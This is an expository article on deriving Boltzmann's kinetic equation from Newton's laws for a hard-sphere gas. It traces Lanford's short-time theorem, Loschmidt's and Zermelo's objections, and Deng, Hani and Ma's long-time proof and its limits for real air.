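Mathematicians first derived Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws in 1975, more than a century after he published it. The derivation holds only for an idealised gas, and for less time than a typical molecule takes to collide once. The proof depends on knowing when molecules about to collide are independent, so it partly answers the question that Kolmogorov set aside.

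### The hard-sphere gas and its equation

The idealised gas is a hard-sphere gas. It consists of N identical balls of diameter ε, which move in straight lines at constant speed and bounce off one another without losing energy. Suppose two balls with velocities v and v₁ touch, and let ω be the arrow of length 1 that points from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Their velocities after the collision are

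v′ = v − ((v − v₁)·ω) ω

v₁′ = v₁ + ((v − v₁)·ω) ω

The balls swap the parts of their velocities that lie along the line of centres and keep the rest. If a ball with velocity (1, 0) strikes a resting ball while the line of centres is at 45 degrees to its path, the two leave at right angles, with velocities (½, −½) and (½, ½). The total momentum is still (1, 0), and the squared speeds still add up to 1. Applying the rule twice restores the original velocities, so a collision run backwards is also a possible collision. The rule does not determine the outcome when three balls touch at once, but the set of starting states that lead to this has zero volume, so a random start avoids it with probability 1.

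The Boltzmann equation follows the density f(t, x, v) of balls at each position and velocity, scaled here so that its total is 1:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = α ∫∫ [ f(v′) f(v₁′) − f(v) f(v₁) ] ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ dω dv₁

All four values of f on the right are taken at the same time and place. The left side describes free motion. Without collisions it would be zero, and the density would travel with the balls. The right side accounts for collisions. Its loss term, −f(v) f(v₁), is for balls that lose velocity v by hitting a partner with velocity v₁. The gain term, f(v′) f(v₁′), is for collisions between balls with velocities v′ and v₁′ that leave one of them with velocity v. The last factor is the speed at which the pair approach along the line of centres, or zero if they are moving apart. It appears because pairs that approach faster collide more often.

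The factor α in front is the collision rate, which is Nε² in three dimensions and Nεᵈ⁻¹ in d dimensions. In three dimensions, to hit a given ball from a direction near ω within a short time, a partner must have its centre in a thin cylinder with a base of area ε² dω. There are N possible partners, which gives the factor Nε².

### Where Boltzmann assumed independence

To count collisions exactly, one needs the pair density f₂, which gives the chance of finding a ball with velocity v and another with velocity v₁ touching it. Boltzmann used f(v) f(v₁) instead, which is correct only if the two balls are independent, an assumption called molecular chaos. Many authors use the name for the independence of all pairs, but Uffink and Valente (2015) point out in *Lanford's Theorem and the Emergence of Irreversibility* that Boltzmann needed independence only for pairs about to collide. If he had instead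 assumed it for pairs that had just collided, the same calculation would have given the opposite sign on the right-hand side of the equation, and his gas would have moved away from equilibrium.

Boltzmann had to assume at every moment that balls about to collide are independent, an assumption called molecular chaos. But Newton's laws determine all later positions and velocities from the initial ones, so they also determine whether the balls that collide an hour from now will be independent. Adding molecular chaos as a further axiom might therefore contradict those laws. Hilbert had complained that physicists added axioms without checking for such contradictions. A derivation may choose the initial state, but it has to prove that molecular chaos holds afterwards.

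### Grad's scaling

For any finite number of balls, Boltzmann's equation is only an approximation, and it can be exact only in a limit. Boltzmann missed this point, according to Dekkers and Landsman's *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025). Hilbert asked for "limiting processes" but did not specify how the size of the atoms should shrink as their number grows. The result depends on how they shrink, as one can see from the figures for air.

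Air at room temperature and normal pressure has about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules per cubic metre. In collisions, a molecule behaves roughly like a ball with a diameter of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, so all the molecules together fill less than 0.1% of the space. A moving molecule hits every other molecule whose centre comes within one diameter of its path, so it sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of π × (3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰)², or 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ m². If the other molecules stood still, it would hit one every 9 × 10⁻⁸ m on average. They move too, which shortens the distance by a factor of √2, to about 7 × 10⁻⁸ m. This distance, the mean free path, is nearly 200 times the diameter. At a typical speed of 470 m/s, a molecule collides about seven billion times a second.

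The balls can be made ten times smaller in the same box. If their number grows a thousandfold, they fill the same share of the space, but the mean free path becomes ten times shorter. Repeating this without end gives infinitely many collisions in any stretch of time. If their number grows only tenfold, the mean free path becomes ten times longer, and in the limit there are no collisions. Boltzmann's equation requires the case in between, where the number grows a hundredfold. The mean free path then stays the same, and the filled share of the space becomes ten times smaller.

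The American mathematician Harold Grad identified this case in a handbook article of 1958, 58 years after Hilbert's lecture. N grows and ε shrinks while α stays fixed, which is now called the Boltzmann–Grad limit. This gave the task a precise statement that, unlike Hilbert's sentence, can be proved or refuted. N balls are placed at random, independently except that they may not overlap, each with density f⁰, and they move by Newton's laws up to time t. The statement to be proved is that the share of balls in any given range of positions and velocities converges, in the Boltzmann–Grad limit, to the share given by the solution of Boltzmann's equation that starts from f⁰. Deng, Hani and Ma also credit Grad with turning the problem into "a concrete mathematical question".

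The drawback of this precision is that the gas in the limit has zero density. Uffink and Valente conclude that results about such a gas can hardly be relevant to real gases. That seems too harsh for air, where molecules already fill so little of the volume, but a theorem about a limit does not by itself establish how close air is to that limit.

### Lanford's proof

Oscar Lanford gave the first proof in 1975 and published a second account, *On a derivation of the Boltzmann equation*, a year later. He assumed that f⁰ is continuous and falls off at high speeds at least as fast as a bell curve. Others filled in missing details over the following decades. Saffirio (2016), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation*, divides the argument into two parts. Lanford first wrote the density of a single ball as an infinite series and proved that it converges. He then showed that each term tends to the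 matching term for Boltzmann's equation.

Let f₁ be the probability density for one ball, f₂ for two balls, and so on. The density f₁ changes by free motion and by collisions, and the collisions depend on f₂:

∂f₁/∂t + v·∇f₁ = C f₂

Here C counts collisions as the right side of Boltzmann's equation does, except that it uses the true pair density for two balls whose centres are ε apart. Similarly, the equation for f₂ contains f₃, the equation for f₃ contains f₄, and so on. Physicists call this chain the BBGKY hierarchy, after Bogoliubov, Born, Green, Kirkwood and Yvon. It is exact, so it is as hard to solve as Newton's laws and just as reversible. If f₂ were exactly the product of two copies of f₁ and the balls had no size, the equation for f₁ would be Boltzmann's.

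Integrating the equation for f₁ over time gives the density at time t as the initial density carried along by free motion, plus the effect of all collisions at earlier times s, which involves f₂(s). We can replace f₂(s) with a similar formula containing f₃, then do the same for f₃, and so on. The result is a series whose nth term contains n collisions and depends only on the initial density of n + 1 balls, which is known.

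Each term can be pictured as a collision tree. We start with the chosen ball at time t and follow it backwards. At some earlier time, we add a second ball touching it. For the loss term, the two continue backwards with the velocities they have. For the gain term, they have just collided, so we first replace their velocities with those before the collision. Further back, we attach a third ball to either of these, and continue until n balls have joined and we reach time zero. We then take the initial density of the whole group, with a minus sign for each loss, and add up the results over all possible times, velocities and directions of impact.

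There are n! trees with n added balls, because the first new ball can attach to one ball, the second to two, the third to three, and so on. But the attachments have to come in order, and the ordered lists of n times between 0 and t have a total volume of only tⁿ/n!, so the factorials cancel. Saffirio bounds the nth term by a constant times (t/t₀)ⁿ, where t₀ is comparable to the mean free time, the average time between a ball's collisions. The sum 1 + t/t₀ + (t/t₀)² + … is finite when t is less than t₀. The same bound holds however small the balls are, so one can take the limit term by term.

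The series for Boltzmann's equation has the same trees, but its balls are points, which never touch except where the tree joins them. Hard balls in a tree can also collide a second time, or meet after being linked by a chain of earlier collisions. Such an event, called a recollision, breaks independence because earlier collisions already connect the two balls. Lanford had to show that recollisions become negligible. If two balls are a distance r apart, they will meet only if their relative velocity points into a narrow cone, which contains about ε²/(4r²) of all directions. For air, with r equal to one mean free path, this is less than one direction in 100,000, and it tends to zero as ε does. The difficult cases are those where the balls are still close together or barely move relative to each other. Without recollisions, the paths in the two kinds of tree differ only by shifts of a few diameters,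 which also vanish.

Lanford therefore proved that f₁ converges to the solution f of Boltzmann's equation up to a positive time. He also proved that, for almost all positions and velocities, f₂ converges to the product of two copies of f, f₃ to the product of three, and so on. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, meaning that independence at the start implies near-independence later. It also means that f describes a single gas and not just an average over many. The variance of the share of balls in a given region depends on the difference between f₂ and the product of two copies of f₁. Since that difference tends to zero, the actual share is close to its expected value in nearly every run. For this reason, *Statistical dynamics of a hard sphere gas* (2020) presents Lanford's theorem as a law of large numbers, like the one for coin tosses.

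### Why the proof stops so early

Lanford's method is guaranteed to work for about a fifth of the mean free time, according to an estimate by Herbert Spohn that Uffink and Valente quote. In air this is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ s, during which a molecule moves about 10⁻⁸ m and about one molecule in five collides.

The limit comes from the way the proof bounds the series. It adds up the sizes of all the terms and ignores their signs, so gains and losses reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, compare this, with some exaggeration, to replacing Boltzmann's equation by

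∂f/∂t = f²

If f starts at the value a, the solution is a/(1 − at), which becomes infinite at time 1/a. Its series, a(1 + at + a²t² + …), converges only before then. The density of a real gas need not become infinite, because the losses limit its growth, but the proof does not use them.

Lanford observed that his argument could be restarted from the state reached just before t₀ if his initial bound on the densities held at all later times, but nobody could prove that it did. The independence he proved at time t was also weaker than the independence he assumed at the start, because it excluded pairs of balls whose paths, followed backwards, meet between time zero and t. The set of these pairs grows with t. Bodineau and colleagues regard this loss of independence as inseparable from the irreversibility of Boltzmann's equation, not as a defect of technique.

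### Reversed velocities and returning states

Boltzmann had drawn from his equation a result known as the H-theorem. Let H be the integral of f log f over all positions and velocities, so that −H is a measure of entropy. Free motion leaves H unchanged. Collisions change it at a rate of −α/4 times the integral of

[ f(v′) f(v₁′) − f(v) f(v₁) ] × [ log( f(v′) f(v₁′) ) − log( f(v) f(v₁) ) ]

weighted by the speed of approach. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the two brackets always have the same sign, and H can never rise. It stays constant only when every collision leaves the sum of log f for the two balls unchanged, which makes the velocities follow a bell curve.

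In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that Newton's laws cannot imply this. If a gas runs for a while, so that H falls, and every velocity is then reversed, the balls retrace their paths and H climbs back to its starting value. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) gives his example, a gas in which one molecule has all the energy and the others are at rest. The energy soon spreads, but after a reversal all of it would return to the first molecule.

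Ernst Zermelo raised a different objection in 1896, using a theorem of Henri Poincaré. An isolated mechanical system in a closed box returns arbitrarily close to almost any starting state, so H cannot fall forever. According to *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics* (2008), Zermelo's paper also contains an argument that does not rely on recurrence. One such argument uses Liouville's theorem, which states that the motion preserves volume in the space of states. The average of any quantity over all states of a given energy therefore stays constant. If entropy never fell along any path but rose along some of them, its average would rise, which is impossible.

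Both objections are correct. Boltzmann replied that they concern extremely rare states, and one can check this kind of reply in a toy model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest proposed in 1907. Two urns hold 100 numbered balls. At each step, a number is chosen at random and that ball moves to the other urn. Dekkers and Landsman calculate that the average share of balls in the first urn approaches one half, and that its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2/100 at every step. If all the balls start in the first urn, it holds 57% of them on average after 100 steps and just over 50% after 300. Yet every move is as likely as its reverse, and all the balls will eventually return to the first urn. The average wait is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. This wait doubles with each added ball, and a litre of air has about 10²² molecules.

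Lanford's theorem makes the reply to Loschmidt exact for the hard-sphere gas. It covers all initial states except a share that tends to zero. Reversed states are among the exceptions because balls that have just collided are not independent. Such pairs make up a vanishing share of all pairs and do not affect later collisions while they fly apart, but after a reversal they are the pairs about to collide. Grad had described this in 1958, writing that the small exceptional set "has now become exactly the set" that governs f. The density f looks the same in a reversed state as in an ordinary state with the same positions and opposite velocities, so measuring f cannot distinguish the two.

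The limit also answers Zermelo's objection within the scope of Lanford's theorem. Poincaré's theorem applies to any fixed number of balls, N, but the time they take to return close to their initial state grows enormously with N. Lanford fixed a time interval first and then let N grow, so in the limit the balls never return within that interval. The interval is short but long enough for H to fall by a definite amount. Lanford concluded that his results "show unambiguously that there is no contradiction" between reversible molecules and the H-theorem.

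### What remains in dispute

*Time Irreversibility Problem and Functional Formulation of Classical Mechanics* (2009) objects that a very long recurrence time does not remove the contradiction, and that Boltzmann gave no clear mechanism by which a gas relaxes to equilibrium. The objection about the mechanism was fair in 1896 but is weaker now, at least for dilute gases, because the collision trees describe the mechanism in detail. The contradiction arises only if the H-theorem must hold for every initial state and for all time, which Lanford did not prove.

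A more puzzling dispute is about where the irreversibility comes from. Newton's laws have no preferred direction of time, yet Boltzmann's equation, which is derived from them, does. Lanford at first attributed the irreversibility to taking the limit. He later pointed out that this cannot be enough, since a similar limit for particles with weak, long-range forces leads to the Vlasov equation, which is reversible. In his 1975 paper he had also stressed the need to write collisions in terms of the velocities before impact. Spohn and Joel Lebowitz instead attributed the irreversibility to the initial condition, because it treats pairs of particles that are about to collide differently from pairs that have just collided.

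Uffink and Valente reject all these answers and argue that the theorem contains no asymmetry in time. Calculating backwards from the same independent balls at time zero gives the equation with the opposite sign, so entropy was higher before time zero as well as after it. Ardourel (2016), in *Irreversibility in the derivation of the Boltzmann equation*, replied that the limit and the choice of velocities before impact are both needed, and that together they do introduce a direction in time.

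Dekkers and Landsman think much of this confusion comes from looking for a single cause and from treating an irreversible equation as if it were an arrow of time. In their account, the equation requires the combination of a description by f instead of by individual balls, independent initial data, the limit and the hard-sphere dynamics. The equation fails when run backwards from a later state, and in this sense it is irreversible. But the whole setup is symmetric about time zero. The Ehrenfests' urns behave in the same way: if all 100 balls are in one urn at some point during a long run, one ball was in the other urn a step earlier, and one will be there a step later.

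This seems the best account of what Lanford proved, but it leaves a gap. If a gas sits in one half of a box at noon, the theorem correctly predicts that it will spread out. The same reasoning, applied to the minutes before noon, implies that the gas gathered there by itself, even if somebody actually pushed it there with a piston. Ruling this out requires assuming that the molecules are independent at the beginning of an experiment and not at its end. Many philosophers trace such asymmetries to the past hypothesis, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) describes how this hypothesis also answers Zermelo's recurrence objection, because we will presumably not observe a recurrence in a universe still so far from equilibrium. Dekkers and Landsman doubt that the past hypothesis explains why molecules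 start out independent, and call justifying that assumption a major open problem.

### Extensions up to 2023

For almost fifty years, mathematicians extended Lanford's theorem in many ways, but not to the longer times needed to describe fluids. A gas behaves like a fluid only after its molecules have collided many times, and the theorem covers a fifth of the average time between collisions. In 2013 Gorban and Karlin still listed validity for "a fraction of the collision time" as the highest achievement in this part of Hilbert's problem.

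Some results concern particles that repel each other smoothly over a short distance, instead of hard balls. Francis King treated this case in an unpublished thesis of 1975, and for decades people regarded it as a simple extension. Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier found it to be delicate when they worked it out in *From Newton to Boltzmann*. A collision between soft particles takes time, and it can take very long if the particles approach slowly or almost head-on, so a third particle may interfere. Their proof also needed a technical condition on the force so that they could calculate the point of impact from the angle of deflection. Mario Pulvirenti, Chiara Saffirio and Sergio Simonella removed that condition in 2014 by avoiding the calculation, and they included some forces that attract as well as repel.

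For some repulsive forces they also showed that the error is at most a constant times a power of ε, with an exponent below 1/6. In units of length that make the collision rate 1, the diameter of an air molecule is about 10⁻³, and its sixth root is about a third. The bound is therefore no better than about a third of an unspecified constant, which is too weak to be useful for real air. Forces of infinite range lack even a bound like this. Every particle then deflects every other one slightly, and the gain and loss terms are infinite if taken separately. Ayi, in *From Newton's law to the linear Boltzmann equation without cut-off*, found that Lanford's strategy no longer works by itself, and derived only the simpler linear Boltzmann equation for this case.

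*About Lanford's theorem in the half-space with specular reflection* (2021) added a flat wall that the balls bounce off, apparently for the first time in a rigorous derivation. Bodineau, Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Simonella described the small random fluctuations of the gas around Boltzmann's prediction and the probability of large departures from it. These results hold only for short times, because each proof depends on the same kind of series.

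There were two ways around the time limit, but neither covered a gas under ordinary conditions. In the 1980s Reinhard Illner and Pulvirenti studied a thin cloud of balls expanding into empty space. Their theorem holds for all times. The cloud is so thin that a typical ball may never collide, and those that do soon fly apart, so the number of collisions stays small and the series converges.

The other way was to stay close to equilibrium. Take a gas in equilibrium and disturb the initial distribution of just one ball. Its density then obeys the linear Boltzmann equation, in which the known bell curve replaces the unknown density of its collision partner. Because equilibrium does not change, it provides the bound that Lanford lacked at later times. Henk van Beijeren, Lanford, Lebowitz and Spohn used this in 1980, and in 2016 Bodineau, Gallagher and Saint-Raymond followed the ball through so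 many collisions that its path became Brownian motion, the random wandering of a dust grain in water. Disturbing all the balls slightly and in the same way gives the linearized Boltzmann equation, for which there were also long-time results. *The propagation of chaos for a rarefied gas of hard spheres* (2016) calls such cases "very restrictive perturbative regimes". They leave out the product of two unknown densities that makes Boltzmann's equation hard.

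Neither kind of help is available far from equilibrium. Calculations by Robert Patterson, Simonella and Wolfgang Wagner suggest that, over a time comparable to the mean free time, the groups of balls linked by collisions suddenly grow until one group contains a sizeable share of the gas. A proof that follows whole groups then has too many histories to add up. The equation is also a difficulty because nobody knows whether it has only one solution for each initial state. Ronald DiPerna and Pierre-Louis Lions proved in 1989 that solutions exist for all times, but only in a very weak sense. Smooth solutions for all times are known only in special cases, such as near equilibrium. To prove a theorem for long times, mathematicians therefore had to assume that a smooth solution exists and find a way to use it to control the balls. Deng, Hani and Ma made this assumption in 2024 when they removed Lanford's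 limit.

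## Deriving the Boltzmann equation for long times

In August 2024, Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed Lanford's time limit with a proof of about 200 pages. Their paper, *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, proves that a hard-sphere gas in open space follows Boltzmann's equation for as long as the equation has a well-behaved solution. In 2025 they extended the result to a gas in a periodic box, which they needed to derive the equations of fluids.

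### The theorem

The balls move in d dimensions, where d is at least 2. Their initial states are random and independent, except that the balls may not overlap. The number of balls is also random, with an average of about 1/εᵈ⁻¹, so that the collision rate α is 1. The number varies only to shorten the calculations, and the theorem also holds for a fixed N.

The main assumption concerns Boltzmann's equation alone. Starting from the initial density f⁰, the equation must have a solution f up to some time T with

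f(t, x, v) ≤ A e^(−2β|v|²)

for some positive numbers A and β. This keeps the density finite and makes very fast balls very rare. The initial density and its slope in space must obey similar bounds, which have to shrink far away so that the total amount of gas is finite. If ε is small enough, then

∫ | f_s(t, z₁, …, z_s) − f(t, z₁) ⋯ f(t, z_s) | dz₁ ⋯ dz_s ≤ ε^θ

at every time t up to T. Each z stands for the position and velocity of one ball, f_s is the joint density of s balls, and θ is a positive number that depends only on the dimension. For s = 1, the inequality means that the density of a single ball is close to Boltzmann's f. For larger s, it means that the balls are nearly independent, apart from the rule against overlapping. It holds for groups of up to |log ε| balls.

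T can be as large as one likes as long as the solution f lasts until then, so if f blows up, the theorem still covers every earlier time. For a general initial density, the standard method guarantees a smooth solution only for about as long as Lanford's proof works, so the theorem improves on Lanford's result only if the solution lasts longer than that. Seiji Ukai proved in 1974 that smooth solutions near equilibrium last forever, so the improvement there is unconditional once the theorem covers a periodic box.

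The new theorem of Deng, Hani and Ma is weaker than Lanford's in one respect. It bounds only the total error, so f₁ may be far from f on a small set of positions and velocities, whereas Lanford bounded the error at almost every position and velocity.

### Why Lanford's proof cannot simply be restarted

Deng, Hani and Ma divide the time from 0 to T into layers of equal length τ, short enough for a new series to converge in each. This is enough for Boltzmann's equation, because the bound A holds at the start of every layer and so the same τ works for all of them.

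It does not work so easily for the balls, which are independent only at time 0. By time τ some have collided, so the second layer starts with correlated balls. Deng, Hani and Ma use an argument close to Loschmidt's to explain why one cannot prove that the correlations are small at time τ, deduce from this alone that they are small at 2τ, and continue in this way. Suppose that small correlations at the start of a layer were enough to make the gas follow Boltzmann's equation through that layer. If every velocity were reversed at time τ, the correlations would be the same size as before by the usual measures, so the reversed gas would also have to follow Boltzmann's equation, and H would go on falling. But the reversed gas retraces its path to the initial state, where H was higher.

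Getting through the next layer therefore requires knowing both how large the correlations are and which collisions produced them.

### Following the correlations back

Deng, Hani and Ma measure correlations by quantities called cumulants. For two balls, the cumulant is the joint density minus the product of the single densities. For three balls, one also takes away what the pairs already account for:

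E₃ = f₃(1,2,3) − f₂(1,2) f₁(3) − f₂(1,3) f₁(2) − f₂(2,3) f₁(1) + 2 f₁(1) f₁(2) f₁(3)

In Bernstein's example of two coin tosses, the three events each have probability 1/2 and are independent in pairs, so each pair has a cumulant of 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. For all three together, the formula gives 1/4 − 3/8 + 2/8 = 1/8, which shows a dependence that the pair cumulants do not detect.

At the end of each layer, the joint density of a group of balls is written as a sum. In each term, some balls are independent, each with a density close to Boltzmann's f, and a cumulant describes the correlations among the others. The aim is to prove that the cumulant of s balls has total size at most ε^(cs) for some positive c.

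Deng, Hani and Ma expand only the cumulants. They trace the correlated balls back through the previous layer to find which balls these collided with. They stop tracing any ball that was independent at the start of that layer, because the assumed solution f already controls its density. They trace the correlated ones back through another layer, and so on to time 0. Expanding everything to time 0 would bring back the divergence that limited Lanford's proof to short times. They can expand the cumulants that far because the cumulants' powers of ε outweigh the growing number of terms. Deng, Hani and Ma know of no earlier use of such a partial expansion.

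### Drawing a molecule

Each term in the expansion of a cumulant corresponds to a pattern of collisions, which Deng, Hani and Ma draw as a diagram called a molecule. Each point, called an atom, stands for a collision, and each edge stands for a stretch of a ball's path. The diagram records which balls meet, in what order and in which layer, but not their positions or velocities.

In *Kruskal-style algorithm for Boltzmann equation molecule reduction*, Bruned and Clarisse (2026) write out a small example with three balls, two collisions and two layers. Time runs upwards in the drawing, and a dashed horizontal line separates the layers. Balls 0 and 1 enter from the bottom, collide below the line and separate. Ball 0 then crosses the line and collides with ball 2, which appears only in the upper layer. The drawing has two atoms and seven edges. Three edges come in from below, three go out above,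 and one, called a bond, joins the two atoms and is the path of ball 0 between its collisions. Balls 0 and 1 start with the density f⁰ at time 0. Ball 2 starts with a density close to f at time τ, because the expansion stopped there.

We now add a third collision at the top, between balls 1 and 2. They have not collided with each other before, but both have hit ball 0, so this is a recollision. The three atoms and the three bonds between them form a triangle, so the molecule contains a cycle.

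A rough count explains why cycles are rare. In the molecule with two collisions, one ball's history involves two other balls, each of which could be any of about 1/εᵈ⁻¹ balls. Each collision has probability about τεᵈ⁻¹, so the powers of ε cancel and leave τ². The triangle also involves only two other balls, but it has three collisions, so a factor of εᵈ⁻¹ is left over. The guaranteed gain is smaller, because balls already close together are much more likely to hit each other.

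Molecules also contain points that are not real collisions. Within a layer, collisions link the balls into separate groups, and the formula must include the condition that balls from different groups never meet. Deng, Hani and Ma write "do not meet" as 1 minus "meet" and multiply out. This produces terms with a minus sign in which two balls pass through each other. They call these events overlaps. Overlaps arise only from the expansion, but they make the molecules considerably more complicated.

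The proof now reduces to bounding the number of molecules and the probability of each. There are at most about C^m × m^ρ molecules with m atoms and ρ independent cycles, where C is a constant, since there are at most about C^m trees and each cycle comes from joining two of the m atoms. If m is at most a power of |log ε|, each cycle multiplies the number of molecules by a power of |log ε|. Deng, Hani and Ma therefore had to show that each cycle multiplies a molecule's probability by some fixed power of ε, which outweighs any power of |log ε| when ε is small enough.

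### The cutting algorithm

The probability of a molecule is an integral over the position and velocity on every edge and the time of every collision. One may do the integrations in any order, but a poor order hides the smallness. Deng, Hani and Ma choose the order by cutting the molecule in two. They treat the edges on one side of the cut as given, integrate over the other side, and cut again until every piece has one or two atoms. They name each piece after the number of edges at each atom that are still free:

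- {3}: a ball hits another whose path is already given. This is a normal collision, and it neither gains nor loses a power of ε.
- {2}: both paths are given, so there is nothing left to choose. This is also normal.
- {33}: a ball hits one given ball and then another. This is good, because few paths lead from the first to the second, and the integral gains a power of ε.
- {4}: two balls collide and neither path is given. This is bad, and costs a factor of 1/εᵈ⁻¹.

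Cutting the triangle starts with the top collision, which is a {4} because no paths are given yet. After its removal, the paths on which balls 1 and 2 arrived count as given. The rest is a {33}, in which ball 0 hits one given ball and then another. If the cumulant is that of balls 1 and 2, the loss is harmless, because the formula contains a factor of εᵈ⁻¹ for each ball. In three dimensions the proof uses a factor of only ε^(1/81) for each {33}, which is far from the best possible but is enough in the limit.

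The triangle is easy, but in large molecules one ball can belong to many cycles. Bodineau and colleagues give the example of a ladder of cycles across two layers. After removing the two atoms at one end, one can remove every further rung as a {33}, so the gain grows with the length of the ladder. Another order may give only one gain for the whole ladder. In other cases no order works. If three balls hit one another many times in succession, the first cycle determines everything that follows, and later collisions add no gain.

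Most of the proof is about finding a good order for cutting up every molecule. Deng, Hani and Ma first pick a lower layer and a block of layers above it, with many of the cycles running between the two. They then trim both parts until neither contains a cycle of its own. This leaves a few basic patterns, each with its own algorithm. For example, if many atoms in the upper part each have two bonds to the lower part, the algorithm cuts up the lower part first, and each of these atoms eventually comes off in a {33}. If each upper atom has only one such bond and these atoms form a few connected groups, the algorithm removes them from the lowest upwards and takes a {33} out of the lower part whenever one appears.

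Bruned and Clarisse went through the algorithm for the basic patterns and, at each step, kept as many of the removed bonds as they could without closing a cycle. The kept bonds form a tree that connects all the atoms. Joseph Kruskal's standard method for finding the network of smallest total weight between given points builds its tree in much the same way.

### Histories with too many collisions

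The bound on the number of molecules works only if molecules are not too large. Deng, Hani and Ma therefore replace the real motion within each layer by a modified one. In this modified motion, a group of balls linked by collisions may contain at most a power of |log ε| balls and at most a fixed number Γ of recollisions. If the next collision would exceed either limit, the two balls pass through each other instead. The limit on recollisions also handles the case of the three balls that keep hitting one another, since they then create at most Γ cycles, which one gain is enough to offset.

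It remains to prove that the real gas almost never reaches these limits. The danger is that a few balls within a few diameters of each other collide many times in a very short time. Here the proof uses a 1998 theorem by Dmitri Burago, Serge Ferleger and Alexey Kononenko, which bounds the number of collisions among q balls in open space by a number that depends only on q and the dimension. So if Γ is large enough, more than Γ recollisions must involve many balls, and these provide enough good pieces.

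Finally, Deng, Hani and Ma compare the density of the independent balls with Boltzmann's f, one layer at a time. The histories without recollisions match the series for Boltzmann's equation, much as in Lanford's proof. The errors grow slowly enough that they are still below a power of ε after the last layer.

### From waves to particles

Much of this method comes from earlier work by Deng and Hani on waves. Physicists describe many interacting waves with the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which corresponds to Newton's laws. The average strength of the waves at each wavelength should follow a simpler equation, the wave kinetic equation, which corresponds to Boltzmann's. Hani and others had proved this for short times by 2019. Deng and Hani then extended the proof to the time over which the waves noticeably affect one another, and in 2023 to the full lifetime of solutions to the wave kinetic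 equation. Quanta Magazine's *Amid Life's Chaos, a Meticulous Mathematician Finds Stability* (2026) reports that the two then worked on Hilbert's problem in secret because so many others were trying to solve it. Ma joined them.

The wave and particle proofs share time layers, the partial expansion, molecules and the {33} as the basic source of gain. Isabelle Gallagher, who had worked on the particle problem for years, told Quanta Magazine that the problems look the same only "if you look at things from afar". The series for waves does not converge unless large diagrams cancel, and the wave proof also raises questions of number theory. The particle proof avoids both difficulties, but it has to deal with overlaps and needs a more complicated cutting algorithm.

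### Why a periodic box needed a new algorithm

In the open-space theorem, the total amount of gas is finite, so its density must fall towards zero far away. Deriving the equations of fluids requires a gas that fills its space, for instance one close to equilibrium everywhere. A periodic box allows this. Its opposite sides are joined, so a ball that leaves on the right re-enters on the left.

The theorem of Burago, Ferleger and Kononenko fails in such a box. A few balls in open space eventually fly apart and never meet again, but in the box two balls can collide head-on, rebound, go round in opposite directions, meet again on the far side, and repeat this forever. In *Hilbert's sixth problem: derivation of fluid equations via Boltzmann's kinetic theory*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) kept most of their own earlier proof but needed a new way to show that such repeated collisions are unlikely.

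Two balls can collide twice in a row only if one of them goes round the box relative to the other. Their relative velocity must then point almost exactly along one of a few directions, which has a probability of about εᵈ⁻¹. Larger groups are harder to analyze. Within a short time, a small group behaves as it would in open space, so the old limit on the number of collisions applies. If the group exceeds that limit, some ball must go a long time between two successive collisions. The ball travels far in that time, so its direction must be much more precise for it to hit the next ball. A {33} with such a gap gains almost ε² in three dimensions, while one without it may gain only about ε.

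Showing that these histories are negligible requires a gain of slightly more than εᵈ⁻¹. In three dimensions, the new algorithm finds either one {33} with a long gap or two {33}s without one, and in both cases a further collision provides the small remaining gain. In four or more dimensions, these gains are too small. Deng, Hani and Ma therefore stated the theorem for the box only in two and three dimensions, though they believed that it also holds in higher dimensions.

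### The condition in ordinary air

The theorem for the periodic box contains an explicit condition on how long and how dense the gas may be:

max(1, α) × max(1, A) × max(1, T) ≪ √(log|log ε|)

Lengths are in units of the box's side, and logarithms are natural. The sign ≪ means that the left side is at most a small constant times the right side. Deng, Hani and Ma do not specify the constant, which depends only on β and the dimension.

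A box of air one metre wide at normal pressure holds N = 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules of diameter ε = 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The collision rate α is Nε², or about 3.4 million. On the right, |log ε| is 21.7, its logarithm is 3.08, and the square root of that is 1.75. The left side is therefore about two million times too large, even before including A and T.

A smaller box has a smaller α. In a box 0.3 micrometres wide, which holds about 600,000 molecules, α is 1. But ε is larger relative to the box, so the root falls to 1.4. The left side can never be less than 1, so it still isn't far below the root. A larger box barely helps. For molecules of this size in a box as wide as the observable universe, the root is only 2.1, however thin the gas. For the root to reach 10, the ratio of the box's width to a ball's diameter would have to be a number with more than 10⁴³ digits. Unless the unspecified constant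 is unexpectedly favourable, no real gas meets the condition.

The error bound is also too weak for numerical use. In three dimensions, the open-space proof gives θ = 1/354,294. For ε = 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, ε^θ is 0.9999, while two probability densities can never differ by more than 2 in total. Deng, Hani and Ma chose this exponent for convenience, and they expect that a refined proof would bring it close to 1 for a single ball. They are less hopeful about extending the time limit. For open space, they suggest that a limit of about |log ε| might be possible. That would still be only 22 for the metre of air. In the box, they expect even a modest improvement to be hard with their methods.

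Boltzmann's equation may still be accurate for air, since the theorem covers only values of ε below some tiny threshold and leaves larger values open. For any fixed α, A and T, the difference between the balls' behavior and the equation's predictions tends to zero as ε does. Physicists trust the equation for air because its predictions agree with measurements, but they lacked a proof that it is compatible with Newton's laws for longer than a fraction of the average time between collisions. Hilbert had asked for this kind of proof, in terms of limiting processes. Estimating the error in a particular vacuum chamber requires a different theorem.

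### Checking and recognition

Specialists took months to begin to understand the proof. "We were so lost and confused," Gallagher told Quanta Magazine. Deng flew to Paris to spend a week explaining it to her and her colleagues. The three authors later rewrote the paper to make it easier to read. As of July 2026, the revised version was set to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, according to Quanta Magazine.

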